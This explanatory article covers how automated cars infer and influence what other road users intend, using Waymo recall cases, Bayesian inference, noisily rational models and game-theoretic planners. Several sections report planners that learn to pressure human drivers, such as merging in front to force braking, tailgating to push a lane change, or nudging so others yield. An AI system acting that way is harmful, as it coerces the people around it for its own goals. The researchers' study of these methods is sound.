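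Asimov's robots have their laws built into their brains, whereas carmakers can change the order of a car's duties with a software update, as Waymo did after its cars passed stopped school buses. Updates make a bad ranking easier to correct, but they also mean that a car may soon use a different ranking from the one an examiner approved.

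## Why the car has to reason about what other people think

Distance rules, traffic laws and scores for progress all depend on what other people will do in the next few seconds. However well its makers rank its duties, a car can't apply them without predicting what people will do. That is difficult because those people are also predicting what the car will do.

### Merging in front of somebody

Suppose an automated car is in a lane that is about to end. Traffic in the next lane is moving at 15 m/s (34 mph), with a 25-metre gap between a lorry and the hatchback behind it. The automated car is 5 metres long, takes four seconds to move over, and aims for the middle of the gap. Whether it will have enough room depends on the hatchback's driver.

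| What the driver does | Gap after four seconds | Room at each end |
|---|---|---|
| Goes 2 m/s slower | 33 m | 14 m |
| Keeps the same speed | 25 m | 10 m |
| Goes 2 m/s faster | 17 m | 6 m |

At this speed, six metres takes less than half a second to cover. So to judge whether the gap is safe, the car has to predict what the driver will do.

Her choice depends on what she wants. She may drop back if she is in no hurry, or prefer to stay ahead of the merging car if she is late for work.

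But what she does depends on what she expects the automated car to do, as well as on her goal. If she is late and thinks the car will wait for her, she can close the gap without risk. If she is just as late but thinks it will pull in regardless, she will probably ease off, since losing a second is better than crashing.

A requirement as simple as "merge only into a safe gap" indirectly refers to what another driver believes about the car, so the car needs some estimate of her beliefs. Those beliefs depend partly on how the makers specified their earlier cars. If automated cars in her city always give way, she will learn to close the gap, so a change in the specification can change the behaviour the car has to predict.

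Suppose the automated car is waiting behind a double-parked van and an oncoming car slows down. Its driver may be making room or looking for somewhere to park. If he is making room, he expects the automated car to go, and the longer it hesitates, the more likely he is to give up and drive on. The danger is that both cars then set off at once.

### Four levels of prediction

Software can predict other people's behaviour at four levels, each of which takes account of something the one before leaves out.

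| Level | What the software estimates | Example at the van |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating motion | Where somebody will be if they carry on as they are | The oncoming car, 100 metres away at 30 mph, will arrive in about seven seconds |
| Inferring a goal | What they are trying to do | The oncoming driver is slowing down to park |
| Inferring a belief | What they think is true | A pedestrian thinks the road is clear because the van hides the automated car |
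| Reasoning about beliefs about oneself | What they expect the automated car to do | The oncoming driver expects the automated car to stay behind the van |

Extrapolating motion works well over short periods, because a heavy vehicle can't change its speed or direction much in half a second. But extrapolation can fail when something moves unusually. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, a few minutes apart, while it was being towed backwards. Cuthbertson (2024), in *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall*, reports that the pickup sat at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane, and that the cars predicted its motion wrongly. Inferring the goal of somebody in the pickup would not have helped, because the pickup went wherever the tow truck pulled it.

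Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that an automated car has no direct access to anyone's intentions or planned manoeuvres, and must infer them from motion, context and traffic rules. A driver who slows before a junction without indicating may be about to turn, or may be reading a street sign.

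*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) describes a story about two dolls that psychologists use to test whether children can infer beliefs. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to her own box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble. To answer correctly, the child has to predict Sally's behaviour from a belief the child knows is false.

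A pedestrian can have a false belief of the same kind. Suppose a woman at the kerb looks left, sees an empty road, and turns to look right. While her head is turned, an automated car comes round the corner from the left. If its software assumes that she knows everything its sensors detect, it will predict that she will wait. But she still believes the road is empty and may step out. People make the same mistake as the software. Gurney notes that their own knowledge often biases them when they try to take the view of somebody who knows less.

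At the fourth level, the other person's belief is about the automated car itself. If the woman has seen the car and steps out anyway, she is probably relying on it to stop.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot that does not account for how people respond to it may stop moving altogether. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, call this the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stays where it is or makes unnecessary detours.

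The simplest cause of freezing is a planner that assumes the worst of everybody. Suppose two pedestrians stand on opposite kerbs of a street 7 metres wide, and the planner rules out every spot that either could reach at a walking pace of 1.5 m/s. The remaining strip of road shrinks by 3 metres every second, and after 1.7 seconds it is narrower than a 2-metre-wide car. At 20 mph the car covers 15 metres in that time, so if it starts any farther away, the planner finds no way past. Slowing down makes the problem worse because it gives the pedestrians more time to get in the way.

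Using probabilities is less extreme but can have the same result. If 20 people each have a 1% chance of stepping into the car's path, and the planner treats them as independent, the chance that at least one steps out is 18%. A planner that allows a risk of at most 5% will stop.

Trautman and Krause argue that the accuracy and uncertainty of individual forecasts have little to do with the problem. Suppose a robot needs a gap 1.2 metres wide to pass through a crowd in which people walk 0.9 metres apart. Even if it could predict perfectly where each person would walk if it weren't there, it would find no gap wide enough. But if two people each move 15 centimetres aside, as people in crowds constantly do, it can get through. The robot freezes because its planner doesn't account for people making room.

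*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) still attributes freezing partly to overcautious forecasts. But it acknowledges that even perfect knowledge of everyone's path would not prevent freezing without a model of how the robot and the people around it cooperate. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues built such a model and tested robot navigation in 488 runs through dense crowds. In a later journal article, Trautman and colleagues argue that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates that people will cooperate.

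Other researchers try to reduce freezing without relying on cooperation. *Frozone* (2020) predicts which pedestrians are likely to block the robot and steers it away from the area where they would do so. The method is meant for moderately dense crowds of up to one person per square metre, and *Frozone* acknowledges that freezing is hard to avoid entirely in denser ones. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't include results for densities that weren't used during development, so nobody knows whether the robots would also succeed at those densities.

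An automated car that freezes can make its situation worse. If the merging car stops at the end of its lane and later accelerates at 2.5 m/s², it needs six seconds to reach 15 m/s, during which the traffic gains 45 metres on it. With its own length added, the car now needs a gap of at least 50 metres, twice the gap it turned down while moving.

Relying on cooperation is also riskier for a car than for a small robot. A slow robot that wrongly assumes somebody will step aside may bruise their shin, but a car that makes the same mistake can kill them. The car's planner therefore can't treat cooperation as certain, and has to make sure the car can still stop if the other person doesn't make room.

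### Bargaining without words

People rarely freeze in traffic, because they settle who goes first without talking. *Negotiating the Traffic* (Chater, Misyak and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a form of tacit bargaining, in which each person works out what the two of them would agree if they could discuss it, and acts accordingly. If two cars meet on a narrow street and only one is next to a space it can pull into, both drivers can see that that car should pull in. The bargain can fail if one driver hasn't noticed the space, or if one of the cars doesn't respond the way a person would.

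In this kind of bargaining, people also read a car's movements as signals. A planner may slow the car slightly because of uncertainty about an object ahead, and a pedestrian may take this as an invitation to cross. *The Halting Problem* (Brown and colleagues, 2023) examines such misunderstandings in videos posted online. It describes Waymo and Tesla cars that failed to give way, and cars that failed to go when somebody gave way to them. People are more likely to post awkward encounters than smooth ones, so the study shows how these exchanges go wrong but not how often.

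The roboticist Rodney Brooks described similar bargaining near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in an early essay on self-driving cars. On residential streets, people often step partly into the road and expect the second car to stop for them, but not the first. Before walking in front of a car at a junction, they look for some sign that the driver has seen them. At busy crossings, they sometimes reward a patient driver by holding back and waving the car through, and they repeat the wave if the driver doesn't respond. A driverless car can't easily acknowledge the wave, so Brooks thought people might stop making the effort.

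He also expected some people to bully automated cars by pretending to step off the kerb. One manufacturer made its trial cars look like ordinary ones because it was worried that other drivers would do something similar.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses the encounter between a pedestrian and a car as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but would rather give way than collide. The more reliably a car gives way, the less reason people have to wait for it. To take invented numbers, suppose a pedestrian loses 1 point by waiting and 10,000 by being hit. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car won't stop is below one in 10,000. She will therefore wait for human drivers if they fail to stop once in 500 times, but step out in front of automated cars every time if they fail only once in a million.

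Millard-Ball sees an advantage in this, because it could make city streets friendlier to pedestrians. But passengers would have slower journeys and might go back to driving themselves.

The delay depends on how many people cross. Brooks suggested that a driverless car might be stuck for hours at a busy crossing. If people arrive at random, one every two seconds on average, and the car needs a ten-second gap to get across, it would wait nearly five minutes on average. That is much less than hours, but far longer than most passengers or the drivers behind would put up with. The model also assumes that pedestrians recognise an automated car and trust it completely, but many would surely hesitate to trust its sensors with their lives.

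A more assertive car gives people a reason to wait. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo had deliberately made its robotaxis in San Francisco more assertive. Refusing to stop for pedestrians would make a car a credible opponent in the game of chicken, but its makers can't allow that, so it has to be assertive in smaller ways, such as setting off promptly on its turn. This works only if the other person has noticed the car and understood what it is doing. A prompt start that would make an attentive driver wait can cause a crash with a cyclist who hasn't seen the car.

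### A police car that zigzags

California's highway police sometimes slow a motorway with a "rolling roadblock", in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, the journalist Mack Hogan recalls being confused by his first one. But he guessed from the swerving and flashing lights that the officer didn't want to be overtaken, so he stayed behind.

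A Waymo car that met a rolling roadblock in autumn 2026 tried to overtake it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. From its motion alone, the patrol car looked like a slow, erratic vehicle that kept leaving space on one side. The reason to stay behind it was the officer's purpose, which Hogan had inferred without knowing any rule about roadblocks.

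### The officer hidden by traffic

A second case involves an instruction the automated car had already obeyed. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, concerning junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* summarises the company's filing with NHTSA, which describes a crash on 8 May.

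An officer signalled to a Waymo car to stop, and it halted at the stop line. Cross traffic then temporarily hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction appeared clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle. Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

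TecnoAndroid concludes that the car kept no memory of the gesture, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* says much the same. This is plausible, but the crash would have looked no different if the software had remembered the gesture and given it too little weight once the junction seemed clear.

To understand the officer's intention, the software would have had to represent him as still being there while traffic hid him. It would also have had to treat "stop" as an instruction that lasts until he withdraws it, just as a red light applies until it changes.

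The software would then need some idea of why he had given the signal. An officer usually stops one stream of traffic to let another through. The vehicles that hid him were probably the ones he had stopped the Waymo car for, so their crossing was evidence that his instruction still applied. A driver who understood this would have been more confident about waiting when the cross traffic appeared.

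What other people believe about the automated car also matters here. When the car stops at the officer's signal, he assumes that it has understood and will stay there. He then turns to the other drivers and waves them on, and they rely on him to have stopped everybody else. If the car moves off early, it breaks the expectation it created by stopping.

A simpler specification could have prevented this crash without any reference to the officer's mind. In temporal logic it might read:

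G( signalled → ( stopped U released ) )

U means "until", so the formula requires the car to stay stopped from the signal until somebody releases it. Following it requires only memory and a way to recognise a release. But the officer may finish his work and drive away without waving anyone on. Under the formula, the Waymo car would then wait indefinitely at a junction where everyone else was following the traffic lights again.

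The engineers could add exceptions for when the officer leaves or a set time passes, but they would have to choose that time. A human driver infers that the instruction no longer applies because its purpose is gone, and can reason the same way in situations that nobody listed. Hogan raises other cases that the formula doesn't address, such as a person who isn't a police officer waving a car through a red light, or an officer sending a robotaxi onto a road where it isn't allowed to go.

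Cautious behaviour near police officers can also cause problems. According to a January 2026 crash report in NHTSA's records, a Waymo car in Los Angeles slowed at a green light because an officer was standing partly in the road, directing traffic. The car began to change lanes, the light turned yellow, and the car stopped before the junction, partly in the next lane. It and an SUV collided, with no reported injuries. Whatever caused the collision, a driver who hasn't noticed the officer has no reason to expect a car to stop at a green light. An automated car therefore has to consider both what the officer wants and what the drivers behind it know.

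### Predicting motion without attributing minds

One objection is that a car can get the accurate forecasts it needs from statistics, without attributing thoughts to anyone. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish methods that treat other road users as part of the environment from methods that model their interactions explicitly. The first kind needs less computation and is easier to train. It also suits what a real car can observe, since it uses other people's recorded movements and doesn't assume access to their intentions.

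Gurney collects evidence that social behaviour often doesn't require a theory of mind. In simulations, very simple programs with a fixed number of states learned to coordinate and to engage in conflict. In one experiment, people responded faster when their view matched that of a figure on a screen, and researchers took this as a sign that participants automatically adopted the figure's perspective. Other researchers found the same effect when they replaced the figure with an arrow, which has no perspective to adopt.

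Reasoning about other minds can also do harm. Gurney cites work in which reasoning about what others think you are thinking helped in unpredictable negotiations but hurt in simpler ones. Wrong inferences about other people's intentions contributed to Waymo's cars driving past stopped school buses.

Gurney therefore proposes that reasoning about another mind is worthwhile only when the two parties know different things. This is a useful test for a car. On an otherwise empty motorway, the driver ahead probably knows everything that matters, so extrapolating motion is enough. A pedestrian behind a van may know less or more than the car's sensors have detected, so the car has to consider what she believes. But the proposal is a theoretical model of a single encounter between two parties in conflict, and nobody has yet tested it in simulation or in traffic.

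The statistical approach covers common situations well because recordings contain many examples of them. It is weaker in situations with few recorded examples, such as a rolling roadblock. It can also mislead when people treat automated cars differently from the human-driven cars in the recordings. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always stop, a forecast based on how they behave around human drivers will be wrong.

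A forecast is also of little use for merging if it doesn't depend on what the automated car does. To compare pulling in with waiting, the planner needs a prediction of how the hatchback's driver would respond to each, which depends on whether she has noticed the car. A statistical program can learn such differences from examples. It would then make many of the predictions that the higher levels are meant to provide, whether or not anything inside it resembles a belief. So the argument about other minds concerns what the car's predictions must take into account, and engineers can choose how the software represents it.

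### Limiting what others are assumed to do

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) relies on limits on other people's behaviour instead of guesses about their intentions. For example, the rear car has to account for how hard the front driver might brake, but not the reason for braking.

In dense traffic, however, RSS can leave the merging car stuck. At 15 m/s, if the car behind is guaranteed to brake at 4 m/s² or more and the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 28 metres between them. The merging car needs that much space both ahead and behind, so with its own length included it needs 61 metres, or about four seconds of travel. If everyone follows the vehicle ahead at a distance of 25 metres, no such gap will appear unless another driver chooses to make one. The car can use RSS to check whether a gap is long enough, but RSS doesn't cover how to persuade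 another driver to open one.

The limits also depend on assumptions made in advance about how people think. The assumption that nobody will suddenly leave the pavement is reasonable for adults who know about the traffic and want to stay alive, but not for a child chasing a friend. RSS can use different limits for children, but the car must then recognise which limits apply.

### Radio links and separate lanes

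If road users could tell one another their plans, the car would have less to infer. The hatchback could signal by radio that it was about to slow down, and a transmitter carried by the officer could have kept sending "stop" while traffic hid him. This would work best between automated cars, because their software can set a plan and follow it. A car with a human driver can transmit its speed and indicator status, but not whether the driver is about to change her mind. Pedestrians, cyclists and older cars would mostly send nothing, so the automated car would still have to predict what they will do.

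Keeping automated vehicles apart from everyone else would remove more of the problem. When Brooks wrote his essay, the United States had only fifteen fully driverless train systems, most of them at airports, and all ran on tracks completely separated from other vehicles and pedestrians. Such trains don't need a system for detecting whether somebody is waving them through. A robotaxi could have the same advantage in its own fenced lane, but it couldn't take passengers to their doors.

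Even a separate lane needs repairs, and vehicles break down in it. Motorways normally have no pedestrians or junctions, yet Waymo's cars drove into construction zones on them and tried to pass the rolling roadblock. California barred the cars from its freeways in November 2026, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

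## How a car can estimate and influence what others will do

An oncoming driver who slows near the double-parked van may or may not be yielding. The software in the automated car waiting behind the van can estimate the probability that he is yielding and compare the risk of pulling out with the downsides of waiting.

### How sure the car must be before it goes

Intention inference often relies on Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability after a new observation. When there are only two possible intentions, the easiest version uses odds:

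new odds = old odds × P(observation if he is yielding) / P(observation if he isn't)

Suppose drivers in this position yield half the time, so the odds of yielding start at 1 to 1. Each time the car checks, a driver who will yield has a 70% chance of slowing slightly, and a driver who won't has a 20% chance. Each time the car sees the driver slow slightly, it therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5.

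Suppose also that the penalty is 100 points for a conflict with the oncoming car and 2 points for waiting. If p is the probability that the oncoming driver is yielding, the expected penalty for going is 100 × (1 − p).

| Slowings observed | Odds of yielding | Probability of yielding | Expected cost of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.78 | 22 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 0.92 | 7.5 |
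| 3 | 42.9 | 0.977 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 150 | 0.993 | 0.7 |

Going is better than waiting only when p is above 0.98. After three slowings, p is still just below that, so the car goes after the fourth.

In general, p has to exceed 1 − (penalty for waiting / penalty for a conflict), so cars that assign different penalties can make different decisions from the same observations.

| Cost of a conflict | Cost of waiting | Required probability | Slowings needed |
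|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.97 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.98 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.998 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.9998 | 7 |

Nobody could say exactly whether the penalty for waiting should be 2 points or 3, yet the choice determines whether the car goes after three slowings or four. By contrast, making the penalty for a conflict a hundred times as large adds only three slowings, because each slowing multiplies the odds.

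That multiplication is valid only if the observations are independent. If the car checks ten times a second, four slowings in a row take less than half a second, and a driver who is slowing at one check is almost certain to be slowing at the next. The four observations then give little more evidence than one. If they give no more than one, the true probability is 0.78, and going has an expected loss of 22 points, eleven times the loss from waiting.

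The calculation also goes wrong if the software leaves out a possible intention. Suppose 50% of oncoming drivers are yielding, 45% are driving on, and 5% are looking for a parking space and will set off again if they don't find one. Drivers looking for a space slow as often as yielding drivers do, so p never rises above 0.91, however long the car watches. Software that omits the parking case would still calculate 0.993 after four slowings and pull out. To tell the two groups apart, the car needs other evidence, such as flashed headlights or the absence of free spaces along the kerb.

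Even if the figure of 0.993 is correct, the car will be wrong about once in 150 times. A robotaxi that met twenty such drivers a day would misjudge one about once a week, and it must still be able to stop when that happens.

### Drivers who mostly do what suits them

An engineer could estimate the 70% and 20% in the example by counting how often drivers slowed in recordings, but no set of recordings covers every combination of speeds, gaps and road layouts. Many researchers instead use a general model of choice in which people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually pick the action that suits them best, and the worse an action is for them, the less often they pick it.

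The version in Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, gives each action a a score Q(a), which includes what the driver can expect afterwards. The probability of the action is then

P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(a′))

where the sum covers every action a′ open to the driver. Only differences between scores matter. If slowing scores 0.85 points more than holding speed for a driver who wants to yield, he slows 70% of the time. If it scores 1.39 points less for a driver who wants to get past, he slows 20% of the time.

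The size of the scores determines how consistently people pursue their goals in the model. If an engineer triples every score, the yielding driver slows 93% of the time and the other driver only 1.5%. Seeing a driver slow once then raises the probability that the driver is yielding from 0.5 to 0.984, and the automated car pulls out after one observation instead of four. An engineer who overestimates people's consistency therefore makes the car's estimates overconfident.

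The model also assumes that people rarely make serious mistakes. If braking scores 10 points more than not braking, the driver in the model fails to brake about once in 22,000 times. That may be realistic for somebody who is watching the road. But a driver looking at a phone doesn't choose to keep going, and the danger ahead doesn't make the mistake less likely. If 2% of drivers are looking at a phone at any moment, the true rate of failing to brake is hundreds of times higher than the model's.

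### Working back from motion to goals

Engineers can run the model in reverse to infer what a driver wants from how that person drives. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, can also supply an automated car's own objective.

Suppose a driver can either close the gap in front of her or leave it open for a merging car. Closing it gains her w points by saving a second, but loses her 2 points by putting her uncomfortably close to the vehicle ahead. Under the noisily rational model, she closes the gap with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2 − w)). This probability is 27% for a relaxed driver with w = 1 and 88% for a hurried one with w = 4. If she closes three gaps out of four, the best estimate of w is 3.1, the value at which the model gives a probability of 75%.

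*An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole paths. It scores a path by its speed, how closely it follows the vehicle ahead, and its jerk. The probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its weighted score, and a program looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable.

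The method attributes everything a driver does to what she wants. If the hatchback's driver closed those three gaps because she hadn't noticed anybody indicating, the program would infer that she was in a hurry. It would wrongly predict that she would close the gap even after noticing the merging car.

### Planning around the other driver's response

A merging car has to predict how another driver will respond to each of its plans. Fisac and colleagues explain that most planners can't do this because they first predict the paths of human-driven cars and then treat those cars as moving obstacles whose paths the merging car can't affect.

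In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that accounts for how human drivers will respond to the car's actions.

1. The planner proposes a path for the automated car.
2. It calculates the best path for the human driver in response, using a reward function learned from human driving.
3. It scores the outcome by the automated car's own reward function.
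4. It adjusts the proposed path to improve the score, and repeats the calculation as the situation changes.

The planner produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a human driver to make her slow down, straddled two lanes to get her to move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get her to go first. A user study suggested that the automated car could change real people's driving in these ways.

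A full model would be a game in which each driver tries to influence the other at the same time. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, simplifies this game because solving it takes too much computation and because people's everyday behaviour tends not to match its solution. That solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own plan. In the simplified version, the automated car picks a path and the human driver responds in the way that is best for them given that path.

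Fisac and colleagues point out that this simplification makes the human a pure follower, who treats the automated car's future path as fixed and accommodates it completely. She would also have to know that path in advance, which is realistic only for very short periods. A planner that makes this assumption can become too aggressive. Suppose the hatchback's driver would lose 100 points in a crash and 3 by braking. The planner predicts that she will brake for any path that gives her time to, so it pulls into gaps that a considerate driver would leave alone. But if she expects the automated car to give way, neither of them brakes.

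### A game in steps of half a second

Fisac and colleagues let the automated car and the human driver respond to each other repeatedly. Their method uses two planners. The strategic planner looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps, with a crude model of how the cars move. At each step, the automated car acts and the human responds with a noisily rational choice. The tactical planner looks only half a second ahead but models the steering and acceleration in detail.

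The strategic planner starts with the last step of the interaction, when there are no later actions to consider. For every possible situation and every action of the automated car, it calculates how likely each human response is, and it records the action with the best average result for the car. It then repeats this one step earlier, using the values it has just calculated for the situations that could follow, and continues back to the present. The result is a large table of values. The tactical planner looks up the value of the situation at the end of its half-second plan and adds it to the plan's score, so it favors movements that lead to a good position in the longer interaction.

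The description has to be crude because the table grows very quickly with each number added to it. A detailed description of two cars takes eight numbers. If each number could take 20 values, there would be 25.6 billion situations, and a third car would multiply that by 160,000. Fisac and colleagues therefore limit the method to one automated car and one human driver, and calculate the table in advance.

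Fisac and colleagues tested their game-theoretic planner on a simulated two-lane highway, where the automated car came up behind a slower human-driven car in the left lane. It first moved close behind the other car to pressure the driver to change lanes. If she stayed in her lane, it changed lanes itself and overtook. They report safer and more effective driving than with existing techniques, but the pressure would be unpleasant for a real driver. They stress that a game-theoretic planner isn't necessarily aggressive, since its behaviour depends on the reward function. In this test, the car was rewarded for being in the left lane, driving slightly faster than the human and being ahead of her.

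### Selfish and cooperative drivers

The same move works on some drivers and not on others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) describe the difference in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* with a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. It is an angle φ that determines how a driver weighs her own gain against somebody else's:

score = cos φ × own gain + sin φ × other's gain

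When the angle φ is 0°, the hatchback's driver considers only herself. At 45° she gives both people's gains equal weight, and at 90° she considers only the other person. Suppose she loses 1 point by letting the automated car merge and its passenger gains 3. She lets it in if 3 sin φ is greater than cos φ, which is true for any angle above about 18°. If she lost 3 points and the passenger gained 1, she would let it in only above about 72°.

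The automated car starts with a range of possible angles and narrows it as it observes her driving. Schwarting and colleagues tested the method in simulated merges and left turns across oncoming traffic, and on NGSIM, a public set of recordings of Californian traffic. Including the angle reduced the error in predicted paths by 25%. The NGSIM recordings contain only human drivers, who may treat an automated car less generously or more cautiously than they treat one another.

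A car can also learn about a driver by provoking a reaction. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) let the planner choose actions that reveal a driver's style or whether she is paying attention. At a junction, for example, the car inches forward to find out whether it can go. They report that this method estimated these characteristics significantly better than passive observation did.

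Bayes' rule explains why. Suppose the car at the van edges out slightly, and 90% of yielding drivers then slow, compared with 5% of the others. Each observation of slowing now multiplies the odds that the driver is yielding by 18 instead of 3.5. Two observations raise the probability to 0.997, so the car reaches its threshold after two instead of four. But edging out takes up some of the oncoming lane, and an inattentive driver is the least able to cope with that.

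### Sorting drivers into styles

Qiu and colleagues estimate how cooperative a driver is in a simpler way. They took 307 lane changes from the NGSIM recordings of one Californian motorway and summarised each vehicle's driving by the average, maximum and variability of its speed and acceleration. A program then sorted the drivers into aggressive, normal and conservative groups. A neural network uses the driver's group and the current distances and speeds to compute a cooperation score between 0 and 1, and a second network uses that score to decide whether to change lanes.

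The decision predicted by Qiu and colleagues' method matched the human driver's in 96.98% of two-second samples. Always predicting that the driver would stay in lane would have been right in 69% of them. A widely used set of hand-written rules was right in 62%, and the best of the other neural networks in 96.5%. On recordings from German motorways, without further training, the method's accuracy fell to 82.28%, so some of what it had learned evidently applied only to the road where it was trained.

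In tests of complete lane changes, the automated car succeeded in 86.83% of them when its planner used driving styles, 83.75% when it didn't, and 78.12% with a standard rule-based model. This shows that styles help to predict motion. But the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the test can't show whether a driver would have made room for the car, which is the cooperation the method is meant to estimate.

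### Drivers who misjudge the car

The hatchback's driver may be mistaken about what the automated car will do. One way to model this is to limit how many steps ahead people reason. Suppose two cars meet where only one can pass. A driver at level 0 doesn't think about the other driver and just goes. A driver at level 1 expects the other to go, so they wait. A driver at level 2 expects the other to wait, so they go.

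Misjudging the other driver by one level reverses the automated car's best action. If the car treats a level 2 driver as level 1, it expects her to wait, and both cars go. Thinking further ahead doesn't help once the car has made this mistake. Gurney notes that people tend to start from their own level of sophistication when they estimate someone else's. He also warns that an agent that misunderstands what kind of interaction it is in can reason deeply and still solve the wrong problem.

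*Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles in Connected Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models mistaken beliefs directly. In a hypergame, players can have different beliefs about what game they are playing. The paper assumes that a human driver knows the general style of each automated car, such as whether it puts comfort or a steady speed first, but not its exact priorities. The driver also ignores improvements too small to notice. The automated cars account for this simplified picture when they interpret the driver's motion. They first calculate what the driver expects them to do, then look for the driver's priorities that would make that motion a sensible response to those expectations.

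They tested this on a simulated one-way road with two lanes. A human-driven car was in the left lane and three automated cars were in the right lane, all travelling at 10 m/s. One automated car was trying to move into the left lane. A trial succeeded if all the cars reached their destinations without breaking a constraint. Every trial with the method succeeded. In 1,000 trials without it, the success rate was low even when the automated cars' estimate of the driver's priorities was nearly right, because they planned as though she knew their priorities exactly.

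The simulation favoured the method because the "human" driver was a program that followed the same model the automated cars used to interpret its behaviour. The cars also knew its destination and shared their own plans by radio. The perfect result therefore shows that the method can recover a driver's priorities when its assumptions are true, but the simulation did not test whether real drivers think this way.

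A second experiment divided a six-second lane change into five stages and updated the estimate of the driver's priorities after each one. The first stage gave the cars no information, because the driver had no reason yet to react to anybody and would have driven steadily whatever her priorities were. Once she had to respond to the merging car, the error in the estimate fell below 4%. The initial lack of information would also be a problem on a real road, where a car often has to choose its first move before the other driver has revealed anything.

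### Learning to share the road by self-play

All these methods contain an explicit model of the other driver. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a driving program without one. They used self-play, a method that earlier programs had used to master games such as Go. The program drove in a simulator full of other cars that it also controlled, and it learned by trial and error over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without using recordings of people.

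It achieved the best results to date on three independent benchmarks, some based on recorded human traffic. In its own simulator, it drove an average of 17.5 years between incidents. This is good evidence that a program can learn to merge, give way and negotiate without engineers building in a theory of mind.

Self-play can also produce habits that work only with other copies of the program. Two copies that meet on a narrow street might learn that the one travelling uphill always goes first. The opposite habit would work just as well in training, so they may not learn the one that local drivers follow.

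Benchmarks are poorly suited to revealing this problem. Rahmani and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that popular traffic simulators still move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recordings. Neither method can reproduce a driver who is surprised, annoyed or unusually generous. They also say simulated drivers should respond realistically when the automated car does something that isn't in the recordings. Earlier surveys had neglected this requirement, but experiments on influence depend on it.

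### When drivers learn how the car behaves

A model of how people drive can become wrong because the car uses it. Suppose the merging car nudges towards the next lane and pulls back if the hatchback doesn't slow. If the hatchback's driver loses 1 point by easing off and 100 in a collision, and thinks only of herself, she eases off when she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the car will carry on. Drivers who have never met an automated car may well think so. Commuters who meet one every morning learn that it always pulls back, and they stop easing off.

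The makers could restore the effect by having the car carry on once in fifty attempts, but that would mean deliberately pulling into a gap that was too short, which the distance rules forbid. Nudging keeps working only on drivers who don't know the car, or who would have let it in anyway once they understood that it was trying to pull in.

The probabilities in Bayes' rule can change in the same way. If drivers find that automated cars always wait at double-parked vans, fewer may yield. If the share who yield falls from a half to a fifth, the probability that a driver is yielding is only 0.974 after four observations of slowing, and the car needs five before it goes. A car that still uses the old share goes after four. The makers can update the share regularly, but each update changes how the cars drive, which may change how drivers respond again.

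Sadigh's thesis uses an uncertain model more cautiously, by examining how far a driver can depart from the learned reward function before the two cars' combined behaviour becomes unsafe. The makers would then know how wrong the model can safely be, but somebody still has to decide how large a departure to allow for. A limit that covers only small deviations from sensible driving would not include the driver with the phone.

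### What the car may do to get its way

Every car influences other road users, even if only by taking up space. An article in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) gives the example of a car that starts to nudge into the next lane, which makes the cars there slow down. People do this all the time, and heavy traffic would hardly work without it. But the Highway Code advises drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, and a planner that searches systematically for ways to make others yield will find more of them than a polite driver would use.

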